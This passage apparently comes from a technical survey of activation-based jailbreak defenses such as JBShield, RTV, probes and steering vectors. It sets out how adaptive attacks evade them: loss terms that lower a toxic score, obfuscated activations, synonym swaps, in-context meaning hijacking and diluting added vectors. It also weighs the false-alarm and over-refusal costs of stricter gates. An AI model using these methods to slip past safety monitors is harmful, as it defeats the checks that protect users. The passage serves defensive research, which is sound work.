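Derya and Sunar tested their attack on Llama 3 8B with 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. The attacker could read JBShield's vectors, calibration data and thresholds, but could only append a suffix to the request. They searched for suffixes with GCG, using up to 600 steps per request, but replaced its usual loss, which targets a particular opening to the reply, with one based on quantities computed from the activations. An attack counted as a success if a judge rated the answer unsafe and the detector had not flagged the prompt.

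They varied which quantity the search tried to reduce. The success counts below are calculated from the published percentages, which are shares of the suffixes found.

| What the search lowered | Suffixes found | Toxic score over threshold | Jailbreak score over threshold | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal direction | 98 | 92.8% | 100% | 6 (6.1%) |
| Jailbreak score | 100 | 100% | 0% | 0 |
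| Both scores, equally weighted | 98 | 72.4% | 27.5% | 14 (14.2%) |
| Toxic score | 94 | 0% | 100% | 47 (50.0%) |
| Refusal direction and toxic score | 88 | 0% | 100% | 47 (53.4%) |

Suffixes that suppressed refusal almost always left the toxic score high, so the detector caught nearly all of them. DAN likewise reduces refusal without removing the harmfulness reading.

The search lowered the jailbreak score below the threshold within a few steps, but the model gave no harmful answers. A prompt with a high toxic score and a low jailbreak score resembles a plain harmful request, which the model already refuses.

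The 50% success rate from lowering only the toxic score suggests that the separation between harmfulness and refusal is asymmetric on this model. An attacker can suppress refusal without changing the harmfulness reading, but lowering the harmfulness reading often removes the refusal too. This is bad for a gated defense because an attacker who keeps the gate from firing will often get past the model's refusal as well.

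The final attack combined two terms. If r points toward refusal, it minimizes

L(x) = cos(h, r) + s_t²

Because the toxic term is squared, its gradient shrinks as the score nears zero, and the search then acts mainly on refusal. (The published formula has a minus sign before the cosine, which fits the paper's plots, where harmless prompts align positively with r.) The attack took only about 40 of the 600 permitted steps on average.

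Derya and Sunar conclude that a good attack needs both terms, but the evidence for this is weaker than their percentages suggest. Lowering the toxic score alone and the combined attack each succeeded on 47 of the 100 requests. The rate rises from 50.0% to 53.4% only because the combined search produced fewer suffixes, perhaps because it couldn't stop until it got a reply that wasn't a refusal. An informed attacker still broke the detector on nearly half of the requests, in a setting where its designers had reported no successful attacks.

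### Why the mitigation still helped

With the mitigation stage running, the combined attack's success rate fell from 53.4% to 30.7%, or from 47 successes to 27. The drop makes sense if the two corrections have separate triggers, whereas mitigation that ran only on flagged prompts should have made no difference to suffixes that had already passed the detector. The attack kept the toxic score below its threshold for all 88 suffixes, so JBShield never added v_t, but the jailbreak score stayed above its own threshold, so JBShield still subtracted v_j every time.

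The subtraction alone still offers some protection. When Zhang and colleagues kept it but removed the addition of v_t, existing jailbreaks on Llama 3 8B succeeded between 0% and 20% of the time, depending on the method. The adaptive suffixes succeeded more often, even though their loss contained no term for the mitigation. A search run with the subtraction active could well find more suffixes that work.

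Derya and Sunar refitted JBShield with 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 prompts of each kind, then reran the search against each new version with full knowledge of its vectors and thresholds. The attack's success rate ranged from 43.6% to 64.1% against the detector and from 26.4% to 38.0% against the mitigation, with no sign that more calibration data helped. This shows that the weakness isn't an accident of one calibration. A defender who refitted JBShield on private data might still invalidate some old suffixes, since the experiment doesn't show that a suffix found against one calibration works against another. All of these results come from a single 8-billion-parameter model.

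### AND, OR and false alarms

The obvious fix is to flag a prompt when *either* score is high. The combined attack left the jailbreak score above its threshold on every suffix, so this rule would have caught all 88.

An OR rule is expensive, however. Suppose the toxic score crosses its threshold on 5% of harmless prompts and the jailbreak score on 4%, and that the two errors are independent. (These numbers are invented.)

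- AND flags 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.2% of harmless prompts.
- OR flags 0.05 + 0.04 − 0.002 = 8.8% of them.

If the two scores' errors were independent, the AND rule would raise 20 false alarms per 10,000 harmless prompts and the OR rule 880. Errors are rarely independent, and the gap narrows if the same prompts tend to trip both scores. In the extreme case, AND would flag 4% of harmless prompts and OR 5%, leaving the AND rule with little advantage.

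Zhang and colleagues took 850 jailbreak prompts made with AutoDAN, which wraps requests in elaborate role-play, and replaced the harmful content with harmless content. The AND rule wrongly flagged 57 of them (6.7%) on Llama 3 8B and 692 (81.4%) on Mistral 7B. By their counts, every prompt exceeded at least one threshold on both models, so an OR rule would have flagged all 850. Few ordinary users write prompts like these, but people who write fiction or run role-playing games might come close.

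An attacker who knew about the OR rule would try to lower both scores at once. There is some evidence that this is hard. Derya and Sunar found that token changes that lowered one score tended to raise the other, and when they weighted the two equally, nearly every suffix still crossed one of the thresholds. But their search was aimed at an AND rule and stopped as soon as the detector no longer flagged the prompt, even if one score was still high. An OR rule would probably make the attacker's job harder, but these experiments don't show by how much.

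CAST supports a different kind of OR rule. Lee and colleagues build separate condition vectors for topics such as hate speech and crime planning, and steer if any of them crosses its threshold. This covers more topics, but it doesn't necessarily give the defense a second chance to catch the same prompt. A request about planning a crime may trip only the crime condition, so an attacker who evades that condition may face no other check. Each added topic also adds false alarms.

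### What a defender can change

The simplest response is to lower the threshold, or to raise it for a gate that opens on low scores, like the one on Hermes 2 Pro. The attacker then has to push the score further, but more harmless prompts also open the gate. Lee and colleagues point out that the threshold can be adjusted to control this tradeoff but did not explore it further. Adjusting it helps little where the scores of attacks and harmless prompts overlap. In the plots of Chua and colleagues, a gate that caught the CodeAttack prompts by their harmfulness component would also steer a large share of benign prompts.

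A defender can also read several layers and tokens at once, as in Representation Trajectory Verification, which Derya and Sunar propose as a replacement for JBShield. An attacker can add terms to the loss for these readings, but this makes the search harder. The gate could also read the reply as the model writes it. Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness signal returned strongly during the replies to DAN and PAIR prompts, and more weakly for CodeAttack. But if the gate fires partway through a reply, the model has already given some of the answer. The refusal signal also returned during these replies, but too late to stop them.

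Other designs replace the hard threshold with gradual scaling. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) train a classifier for each layer that gives every token a value g between 0 and 1, and scale the steering by g. For an added vector, the rule becomes h′ = h + g·α·r. With this form of input-scaled steering, a prompt that would have narrowly evaded a hard gate is still partly steered.

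An attacker can still reduce the amount of steering, as in the earlier toy example, and gradient search can lower a smooth score more easily than it can flip a hard switch. The layers also interact. If steering at an early layer moves an activation toward the harmless side, the later gates apply less steering. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues accept this as reasonable, and it is for their purpose of making text less toxic with little loss of quality. But an attacker might exploit it with a prompt whose activations move back toward the harmful side after the early steering.

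*GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) also gates individual entries of the activation vector. It steers an entry only if that entry reliably distinguishes wanted from unwanted text and its current value looks more like the unwanted kind. With the loss in capability held fixed, adding these gates to the per-token classifiers cut toxic continuations from Gemma 3 4B to 0.48%, compared with 3.52% for the classifiers alone and 6.52% for the unsteered model. The method multiplies all the gates together, so it steers an entry only when every gate is open. This is another AND rule, and it gives an informed attacker more ways to prevent steering, so the selectivity that preserves capability on ordinary text could become a weakness under attack. The tests did not include an attacker who knew about the gates.

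Chua and colleagues try to remove the separation by fine-tuning the model so that harmful prompts activate the harmfulness and refusal directions together, both in the prompt and in the reply. An attack that suppresses only one of them should then fail. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average success rate of the four jailbreak methods fell from 43.0% to 9.2%, and refusals on XSTest fell from 10.9% to 3.5%. CodeAttack's success rate fell only from 35.0% to 29.0%, presumably because its prompts produce no harmfulness reading for training to link to refusal. Chua and colleagues did not test attackers who knew about the method. If the coupling worked as intended, the clear target for such an attacker would be the harmfulness reading, which the suffixes against JBShield lowered.

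A service with a narrow purpose can instead flip CAST's comparison, so that the model refuses everything that doesn't look like, say, a health question. An attacker then has to make a harmful request score as a health question, which may be harder than making it score as harmless in general. This restriction works better for some topics than others. Lee and colleagues could restrict a model to hate speech, which differs sharply from other categories, more reliably than to legal opinions.

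Finally, the defender can remove the gate and steer all the time, but this brings back the needless refusals that led Lee and colleagues to add the gate. Constant steering is practical only if the vector is mild enough not to disrupt ordinary answers, or if the defender can limit it to text that shouldn't contain instructions for the model.

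## Whether compliance requires activations that look harmful

The gates described so far treat an internal state as a sign of a harmful request. They can stop an informed attacker only if the model needs such a state to give a harmful answer. Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024), in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, explain that this premise is attractive because activations cause a model's outputs. A defender who monitors them might therefore detect the cause of a harmful output, however the attacker words the prompt.

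The premise that compliance requires harmful-looking activations is trivially true in its loosest sense, because the activations determine the reply. A detector could always run the remaining layers, generate the reply and judge the text. The interesting claim is that a method using much less compute, such as checking one direction or running a small classifier, is enough. This claim has a strong form and a weak form.

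In the strong form, the model has a single direction v, and it can give a harmful answer only when an activation's component along v exceeds some value θ:

harmful answer ⇒ v·h > θ

If the strong form were true, nobody could beat a linear probe that read v, because any prompt that kept the score below θ would also fail to get a harmful answer. In the weak form, some prompts do get a harmful answer with a low score, but the attacker has to search longer, succeeds less often or gets worse answers. The weak form therefore gives a defender no guarantee. It only makes attacks harder, by an amount that someone has to measure and that better attacks may reduce.

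As with any claim of robustness, high accuracy on known attacks can't establish the strong form.

### What ordinary jailbreaks leave visible

Ordinary jailbreaks tend to leave harm detectable in the model's activations. Bailey and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3 8B with benign conversations and plainly harmful ones, but no jailbreaks. They set each threshold so that the probe flagged at most 1% of benign samples, then measured recall, the share of harmful samples that it caught. Against GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and other standard attacks, a linear probe and a small neural network usually reached a recall of 90% or more. Probes applied to the whole reply did best. Probes built from a difference of means, the method used to find the refusal direction, did worse.

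Such results have encouraged developers to put probes into production systems. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) also found that linear probes were competitive with much larger classifiers on static jailbreak data.

*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) helps explain why the harm stays visible. It distinguishes two groups of attention heads. Jailbreak templates suppress the first group, and switching off only eight of its heads raised the attack success rate on Llama 3 from 0% to over 95%. The second group still carries harmful features during successful attacks, so a detector that reads this group can pick up the harm.

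In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply, and the model continues from there. Since each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, the added words can't change anything the model computed while reading the prompt. Prefilling therefore can't affect a monitor that reads only the prompt's activations, though changing the prompt itself still can. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports an average harm score of 0.975 for harmful prompts that the model went on to answer, 0.966 for those it refused, and 0.055 for benign prompts.

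These findings show that compliance can coexist with a strong harm signal, but not that it must. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026), a study of ordinary jailbreak wrappers, successful attacks usually had lower internal harmfulness scores than failed ones. The score separated plain harmful requests from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.936. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For separating successful jailbreaks from failed ones, the AUROC was only 0.220, and a filter based on the score let through 23 of the 27 successful attacks.

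This is partly a selection effect. A model trained to refuse prompts it recognizes as harmful will tend to answer those whose harm it detects least. The filter still blocked about 2.6 times as many successful attacks as random blocking that affected benign users equally. A second classifier, fitted to predict whether an attack would succeed, reached an AUROC of 0.930 on the wrapped harmful prompts. The activations apparently distinguished the dangerous prompts in a way the harmfulness score did not capture. With labels from a different judge, however, the data could not rule out that the classifier had merely learned which kinds of wrapper tend to work.

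### Attacks aimed at the probe

Bailey and colleagues then searched for inputs that produced a harmful answer while keeping the probe's score low. Their strongest attacks, which used embeddings instead of real tokens, often cut a probe's recall from 100% to 0% while about 90% of the jailbreaks still worked. The strong form predicts that this combination is impossible.

The attacker didn't need to know exactly which detector was in use. Inputs optimized against a linear probe also fooled the neural-network probe, and inputs optimized against probes that read the reply fooled those that read the prompt, but not the other way round. Inputs optimized against probes did not fool anomaly detectors, which learn what benign activations look like and flag anything unusual. But inputs optimized against an anomaly detector that read the prompt also fooled the prompt-reading probes. This is likely because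 fooling the anomaly detector requires activations that resemble benign ones, and a probe that separates benign from harmful then classifies the input as benign.

Bailey and colleagues tested whether a defender could stop the attacks by training on them. Attacker and defender took turns for more than 70 rounds. In each round, the attacker found an input that fooled the current probe, and the defender retrained the probe on all the attacks so far. The new probe caught every earlier attack, but the attacker always found another that it missed. Bailey and colleagues conclude that the model has no single harmfulness direction and can represent harm in a great many ways. They concede that the attacker might eventually run out of options, but they saw no clear sign of it.

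The defender could have caught every old attack for two reasons. Perhaps the activations still contained some trace of harm each time, in a place the old probe didn't measure. Or the new probe may have learned to recognize the attack itself and learned little about harm. This is possible because each round used one set of vectors for all requests.

The team also optimized text suffixes separately for 20 harmful requests, using the model's output probabilities and the probe's score but no gradients. These suffixes lowered the recall of every probe and produced some jailbreaks, but they were less successful than the embedding attacks. The team found no single suffix that worked across requests. A defender could still argue that the gap in the strong form existed only among activations that typed text can't produce.

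Later tests have weakened the case that compliance requires activations that look harmful. The attack on JBShield got below a harm threshold using ordinary tokens. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a probe at a middle layer blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of 300 prompts from an adaptive attack. The highest score among those 300 was −10.5, well below the blocking threshold of −5.2. Some of them may not have gotten a harmful answer, since the block rate measures only evasion. The defender couldn't have fixed this by lowering the threshold, because the probe already blocked 26% of the benchmark's benign prompts, even though its designers had set it to block about 1% of a general collection of instructions.

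A search can also take very little compute. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) tests a probe that reads the first few tokens of a reply. On a Llama model, the probe caught every attack that delayed the harmful content or tried to avoid the tokens it reads. The attacker then generated 21 variants of each attack and kept the one with the lowest probe score. A GCG search scores hundreds of candidates at every step. The probe caught only 65% of the selected variants, and 30% of the attacks succeeded. On a Mistral model, a probe fitted to prefill attacks caught none of the adaptive variants.

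### Ordinary-looking text

The suffixes in many of these experiments are gibberish, which a defender can detect without looking at activations. Two attacks from 2025 change a model's internal state with readable text.

*LatentBreak* (Mura, Piras and colleagues, 2025) replaces words in a harmful request with near-synonyms, favoring those that move the activations toward the average for harmless prompts. On 159 HarmBench requests, success rose from 17.0% to 75.5% on Mistral 7B and from zero to 28.3% on Llama 3 8B, although a check over three random seeds gives 19.5% for the Llama model. Against models trained with circuit breakers, the attack succeeded 5.7% of the time on Llama 3 8B and 23.9% on Mistral 7B, while none of the four white-box attacks in the comparison exceeded 2%.

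The activations were useful feedback for the attacker. Mura and colleagues tested a variant of LatentBreak that, instead of using activations, chose words by how likely they made the model to open with an agreeable reply, as GCG does. On 50 requests to Gemma 7B, the variant succeeded 8% of the time and LatentBreak 54%. On Llama 3 8B, the rates were 0% and 16%.

In the paper's plots, LatentBreak's successful prompts hardly moved from where the original requests had been, while GCG and AutoDAN moved prompts into compact clusters near the harmless ones. LatentBreak's success is therefore weak evidence that harmless-looking activations lead to harmful answers, and a harmfulness probe might still flag most of its successful prompts. Mura and colleagues tested the attack against filters that detect unnatural text, which is a different problem from detecting harmful activations.

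Some of the movement may also reflect a real change in meaning. A language model checked that each substitution preserved the request's intent, but the check was fairly lenient. In one published example, a request about forging a prescription became one about composing a prescription, and the excerpted reply listed what a normal prescription contains. If the activations look less harmful because the request is less harmful, the movement isn't evidence against the premise.

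*In-Context Representation Hijacking* (Yona, Sarid and colleagues, 2025) presents a harder case for detectors, an attack called Doublespeak. It uses context to give a harmless word a harmful meaning, then asks about the harmless word. To see how the model interpreted that word at each layer, the team copied its activation from the layer into a separate prompt designed to make the model name what the activation represents. Averaged over 29 requests on Llama 3 8B, the word kept its ordinary meaning in the early layers and took on the harmful one later. At layer 12, where the refusal direction works best in that model, the ordinary meaning still dominated.

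Yona and colleagues compare this to a well-known type of software bug, in which a value changes after a program checks it. They also suggest that the word may carry a mixture of both meanings, harmful enough to shape the answer but not to cause a refusal. Larger Gemma models fit that explanation fairly well, since they answered after a single sentence of context but refused more often when given many. A judge rated how specific and convincing each answer was, and the attack's average score was 88% on Llama 3 8B, 74% on Llama 3.3 70B, 31% on GPT-4o and 16% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

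Doublespeak appears to fully evade a gate that reads layer 12, but it mildly supports the premise that compliance requires activations that look harmful. The model could answer usefully only because it had worked out the harmful meaning, and that meaning was readable in the later layers. A detector at those layers might catch the attack, but Yona and colleagues left defenses to future work. The detector would also need to read the activations at the substituted word, because the harmful meaning had barely spread to neighboring tokens.

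### Representation Trajectory Verification

If a harmful prompt can look harmless at one layer but not at another, a defender should compare layers. Derya and Sunar built Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV) on this idea, and it is the strongest defense so far against the attacks on probes. They had noticed that prompts with suffixes that beat JBShield shifted between layers. At layer 18, which the search had targeted, these prompts lay between the harmless and harmful groups along the refusal direction, but by layer 32 they had moved back toward the harmful group. Ordinary harmless and harmful prompts did not show this pattern.

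RTV computes the cosine similarity between the activation and that layer's refusal direction at three layers (18, 25 and 32) and the last five tokens. This gives 15 numbers, which Derya and Sunar call a fingerprint, f. They then measure how far f lies from a group of normal fingerprints with mean μ and covariance Σ, using the Mahalanobis distance:

d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

For a single number, the Mahalanobis distance is the distance from the mean in standard deviations. For several numbers, it also accounts for how they normally vary together. As a made-up example, suppose a fingerprint has two entries, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The point (1, 1) is at distance 1.0, while (1, −1) is at distance 4.5. Each entry is one standard deviation from its mean in both cases, but the second combination almost never occurs.

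RTV measures a prompt's distance to a group of 100 harmless prompts (d₊) and to a group of 100 plain harmful prompts (d₋), and flags the prompt when the smaller distance exceeds a threshold. It therefore lets a plain harmful request through and leaves the model to refuse it. Unlike a harmfulness probe, RTV relies on jailbreaks looking unusual, whether or not they look harmful.

At a threshold meant to flag 5% of normal prompts, RTV caught all 164 of the suffixes made to beat JBShield. At a stricter 1%, the rate Bailey and colleagues used, it caught 133 (81.1%). Derya and Sunar also tried nine standard jailbreak methods, with 50 prompts each:

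| Attack | Caught by JBShield | Caught by RTV |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 77% | 58% |
| AutoDAN | 97% | 72% |
| GCG | 98% | 88% |
| In-the-wild jailbreaks | 91% | 96% |
| Five others, including Zulu and Base64 | 97–100% | 100% |

JBShield was calibrated on 30 examples of each attack type, an advantage RTV did not have. RTV's weak result on PAIR still matters, because PAIR only rewords a request and needs no access to the model's internals. Derya and Sunar attribute the result to PAIR prompts looking much like harmless ones. But Chua and colleagues found that PAIR prompts activated the refusal direction, so some of the prompts may instead have resembled plain harmful requests, which RTV also lets through.

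Finally, Derya and Sunar attacked RTV with full knowledge of its directions, statistics and threshold. Two versions of the search, each run on 100 requests, succeeded 4% and 7% of the time. The more successful version averaged 514.5 iterations per request, 13 times as many as the attack on JBShield.

The factor of 13 overstates the iterations a successful attack needed, because most of the iterations went into failed searches that ran to or near the cap of 600. Successful searches averaged 181 iterations in the better version and 70.5 in the other, or 4.6 and 1.8 times the JBShield figure. In this test, most requests were hard to attack within 600 iterations, while a few were fairly easy.

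### A problem in the published equations

How much the 7% is worth depends on the quality of the attack, and here the paper has a problem. The simpler version of the search minimizes

L(x) = −cos(r₁₈, h₁₈) + λ / (d₊² + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The other version applies the first term at layers 18 and 32. According to the text, the first term suppresses refusal and the second pulls the fingerprint toward the harmless group.

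The second term as printed does the reverse. It shrinks as d₊ grows, from about λ/4 at a distance of 2 to about λ/49 at a distance of 7. A search that minimizes this term will push the prompt away from the harmless group, which makes RTV more likely to flag it.

The first term doesn't match the text either. It has the same sign problem as the loss used against JBShield. With r as defined, minimizing −cos(r, h) would strengthen refusal, but the plots suggest that the code used the opposite direction, which suppresses refusal as intended. This is probably right, since about 95% of the searches got past the model's refusal.

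The sign matters because Derya and Sunar attribute the low success rate to a conflict between the two terms. In their account, suppressing refusal lowers the cosine at layer 18, while a harmless fingerprint needs a positive cosine there. But the model doesn't refuse harmless prompts, so an attacker who suppresses refusal at layer 18 moves the activations toward the harmless group whichever way r points, much as the suffix studied by Arditi and colleagues did. Any real conflict must come from the other entries in the fingerprint. The attacker has to make 15 related numbers match at once, and the search has little control over some of them.

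If the second term is only a misprint, the 7% still comes from a real attempt at evasion, though the explanation for it needs revising. Even then, the attempt may have been weak. If a minus sign is missing before the fraction, moving a typical attack prompt from its distance of about 7.1 to the threshold of about 4.7 would improve the loss by only 0.025λ. Derya and Sunar chose the smallest λ they tried, which was well below 1, so a tiny change in the refusal cosine could cancel that gain. The term would have given the search almost no guidance until it was close to the harmless group. If they meant to multiply by d₊² instead of dividing by it, the term would have been strong from the start.

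If the equation describes the attack that Derya and Sunar ran, one of its terms worked against the attack. The 7% would then be the share of requests for which the search evaded RTV despite that term, and it would be almost no evidence of how well a competent attacker would do. The choice of λ fits this reading, because a term that hurts the attack does the least damage at its smallest weight. The choice also fits a correct term that competed with refusal suppression. The code, which Derya and Sunar plan to release after review, should settle the question.

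The PAIR result suggests that 7% is too low in either case. RTV missed 42% of PAIR prompts, though they weren't designed to evade it. That figure measures only evasion, so it isn't directly comparable with a success rate, but an informed attacker could start with the PAIR prompts that pass and keep those the model answers. The attacker could also aim for the harmful group, because RTV passes fingerprints near either group. The published search considered only the harmless group. RTV may well be harder to beat than JBShield, but how much harder is unknown, and all the tests used one 8-billion-parameter model.

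### The form that survives

The strong form of the claim, that compliance always requires activations that look harmful, is false. The embedding attacks contradict it for every probe that Bailey and colleagues tried, and later prompt attacks show that it also fails for inputs a user can type. Defenders therefore can't assume that a harmful answer will raise any particular probe's score.

The weak form has better support, and the best evidence comes from a task unrelated to harm. Bailey and colleagues trained probes to detect when Gemma 2 2B was writing SQL, a language for querying databases, and then searched for inputs that would make the model write SQL undetected. They chose SQL because they could run the code and check whether it returned the right data. The attack evaded the probes, and almost all the replies still contained SQL, but the code was wrong more often. The more layers the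 attack had to evade detection on, the fewer queries were correct. The team also tried and failed to make a model's activations nearly perpendicular to their usual values without changing its behavior, so activations can vary a great deal while a model does the same job, but only within limits.

The jailbreak experiments showed no comparable loss, perhaps because many benchmark requests are easy to answer once the model agrees. A judge that rates how specific and convincing an answer sounds may also miss errors that would stop the instructions from working. If the SQL result carries over, hiding from a detector would degrade the answers most on requests that need careful reasoning, which include some of the most dangerous ones, but nobody has yet shown this for harmful tasks.

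For simpler requests, evasion can be easy. Choosing the best of 21 variants was enough to get past one probe about a third of the time. Against JBShield, lowering the harm score even helped the attacker, because it often removed the refusal too. Monitoring several layers, several tokens and the reply itself should make evasion harder, but defenders need to measure how much harder using attacks that actually try to evade detection.

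## Whether a prompt can overpower a fixed added vector

If a defender removes the gate and adds the same vector for every input, no prompt can switch the steering off. The attacker then has to get a harmful answer from a model whose activations are always pushed toward refusal. A prompt could *overpower* the vector by lowering the activation's component along the refusal direction enough to cancel the push. It could *go around* the vector by producing compliance through other directions while the refusal component stays high. Or it could *dilute* the vector by making the activation larger, so that the same push changes its direction less.

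One prompt may partly overpower the added vector, partly dilute it and partly bypass the refusal direction, but the remedies differ. A larger vector is harder to overpower, though it does little about a route to compliance that doesn't depend on the refusal direction. The natural remedy for dilution is to scale the vector with the size of the activation.

### The linear case

Let r be the refusal direction, scaled to length one, and let s = r·h be a prompt's refusal score. Suppose the model refuses exactly when the score exceeds a threshold θ. Without a defense, the attacker has to lower the score of a harmful request by s − θ. Adding αr raises the score by α, because r·(h + αr) = s + α. The attacker now needs a reduction of

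s + α − θ

Each unit of dose therefore costs the attacker one more unit of reduction.

Benign prompts receive the same dose. Let b be the highest score among the benign prompts that the model has to keep answering. The model still answers that prompt only if b + α ≤ θ, so the dose can't exceed θ − b. At this largest dose, the attacker needs a reduction of

s + (θ − b) − θ = s − b

If the defender won't accept refusing any benign prompt, the attacker never has to lower the harmful request's refusal score further than the highest score among benign prompts, wherever the threshold is set.

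For an illustration with invented numbers, take s = 6, θ = 2 and b = −2.

| Dose α | Harmful request's score | Reduction the attacker needs | Benign prompt's score | Response to the benign prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | −2 | answers |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 0 | answers |
| 4 | 10 | 8 | 2 | answers, with no margin |
| 6 | 12 | 10 | 4 | refuses |

The defender can double the amount the attacker must overcome, from 4 to 8, and the model will still answer this benign prompt. If the added vector is any larger, the model refuses the prompt.

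### A constant vector is a bias term

A steered model computes g(h(x) + αr), where h(x) is the output of the layers before the edit and g stands for the layers after it. Because αr is the same for every prompt, it acts as a bias, the constant that many neural-network layers add to their output, so the defender could store it with the model's other parameters and drop the separate steering step.

An attacker who knows αr therefore faces an ordinary differentiable model with one extra parameter vector. Because the vector is constant, adding it doesn't itself block or distort the gradients that GCG needs. It does shift the activations that later layers receive, which changes the gradients, so the attacker has to run the search with the vector in place. The attacker can run GCG on this model, but that doesn't make the attack likely to succeed, because undefended models are also differentiable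 and vary widely in how well they resist GCG.

### Where the linear picture breaks

The linear case ignores normalization. *Angular Steering* (2025) points out that Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 rescale activations before each attention and feed-forward part, so adding a vector amounts to rotating the activation. Each layer then responds roughly to the ratio (s + α)/p, where p is the length of the part of the activation perpendicular to r. If p is 20 in the example above, the threshold score of 2 corresponds to a ratio of 0.1, and the harmful request with a dose of 4 has a ratio of 0.5. An attacker who can't lower s could instead reach the threshold by raising p to 100, five times its original value. Without the added vector, tripling p would be enough.

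The steering literature shows that the dose a vector needs depends on the size of the activation it modifies. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) describes an effective vector that was nearly ten times as long as the activation. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) finds that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model needs much lower doses than a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and attributes this partly to Qwen's larger activations. For this reason, *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports each dose as a fraction of the typical activation length at that layer. But these differences are between layers and models, so they don't show that a prompt can make its own activations five times as long.

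A defender can guard against dilution by scaling the added vector by the length of each activation, as *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) does with the rule h′ = h + k‖h‖r. If s isn't negative, the ratio then can't fall below k, however large p becomes. CounterSteer shrinks the activation back to its original length after the edit, but this doesn't prevent dilution because the angle of the turn still depends on that original length.

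The layers after the edit also respond to it. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) splits the effect on the model's output scores into the added vector, which the residual stream carries to the end, and a remainder that comes from the later layers. The linear case leaves out the remainder. A prompt also influences the later layers and might cause them to write in the opposite direction to the vector or to rely on other directions. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) similarly describes defenses that project activations using a fixed subspace as brittle, because later computation can bypass the subspace.

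If the defender steers several layers, the added vectors sum, apart from whatever the layers in between undo. Benign prompts also receive the total, so in the linear case spreading the steering across layers gains nothing. It could help in a real model if several layers each read the refusal direction, since the attacker would have to keep the score low at all of them.

Steering the generated tokens adds the vector again at every step of the reply, while the prompt stays the same, so the prompt's influence has to last for the whole answer. But each compliant word the model writes becomes context for the next one, so the attacker's hardest task may be getting the model to write the first few.

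### How far suffixes push activations

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) measures how suffixes move activations in undefended models. It defines *suffix push* as the drop in the refusal component that a suffix causes, and *orthogonal shift* as the distance the suffix moves the activation at right angles to the refusal direction. Overpowering an added vector requires suffix push. An orthogonal shift could reflect going around the vector, dilution or irrelevant changes.

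The team ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests, using a different random seed each time. This gave 10,000 suffixes for each of four models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. They then tried each suffix on the other 99 requests. When push was one standard deviation larger, the odds of a jailbreak were about 4 times as high on Llama 3.2 1B and about 35 times as high on Llama 2 7B, with the other two models in between.

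Push predicted jailbreak success more strongly than orthogonal shift did on all four language models when both were included in one statistical model with the request's original refusal score. Orthogonal shift raised the odds of a jailbreak on two models and lowered them on the other two. Requests that started with a higher refusal score were harder to jailbreak on three of the four, as the linear case predicts.

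These are correlations, so the team also changed the search. Adding a reward for push to GCG's loss on Llama 3.2 1B raised successes from 552 to 855 in 40,000 trials at the best setting, though two of the six settings did worse than plain GCG. A reward for orthogonal shift raised successes from 29 to 53 in 2,000 trials. Both kinds of movement can evidently help an attacker, at least in small amounts.

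None of this shows how large a push is compared with a defender's dose. The best evidence is the suffix that Arditi and colleagues studied, which lowered the refusal component to about the level of harmless prompts. An average harmless prompt scores lower than the one nearest the threshold, so this reduction would exceed the s − b needed against the largest harmless dose. That assumes the suffix lowers the component by as much after the vector is added, and the evidence comes from one suffix on one small model.

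A suffix may not be able to suppress refusal much further. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) breaks activations into separate features and turns down those related to harm. The more a suffix token had already suppressed refusal, the less this intervention added. One explanation is that both block the signal through which harmfulness normally triggers refusal. Such a suffix can make a request score like a harmless prompt, but then has no more of that signal to remove. It would probably fail against a defender who exceeded the cap and accepted some needless refusals.

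### How many examples offset a dose

A prompt can also build up influence through examples. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 questions with answers that fit a persona, such as a psychopathic one. They also steered the model toward or away from the persona. Their formula for its next answer is

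log-odds of a persona-like answer = c + aα + γN^q

N is the number of examples, α is the steering strength (negative when steering works against the persona), and c is the model's starting inclination. The constants a and γ scale the effects of steering and of examples, respectively, and q lies between 0 and 1, so each additional example has less effect than the one before. On steering strengths not used to fit the formula, its predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

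Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the persona takes over:

N* = (−(c + aα)/γ)^(1/q)

Suppose c = −2, γ = 1 and q = 0.5 (invented values). Without steering, the persona takes over after 2² = 4 examples. Steering that subtracts another 4 from the log-odds raises this to 6² = 36. The attacker needs nine times as many examples to supply three times as much evidence. A fixed vector could therefore make this attack require many more examples, and a short context window might prevent it altogether.

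The formula describes average answers to yes-or-no questions, and the pattern broke down at very large doses. It also doesn't show whether the examples overpower the vector or go around it. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) studied this question in the activations of small models in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. They placed up to 64 harmful requests with compliant answers before a new harmful request. On Llama 3.2 1B, 32 to 64 examples were enough to bypass refusal. As examples accumulated, the activations moved away from those the model has when someone subtracts its refusal direction. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the examples defeat refusal by a different means than subtracting that direction, which would be an example of going around.

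However, they measured the total distance between activations. A long context changes an activation in many ways, so the component along the refusal direction could have fallen while the total distance grew. Measuring that component separately would help determine which mechanism explains the examples' effect.

### Small edits to the wording

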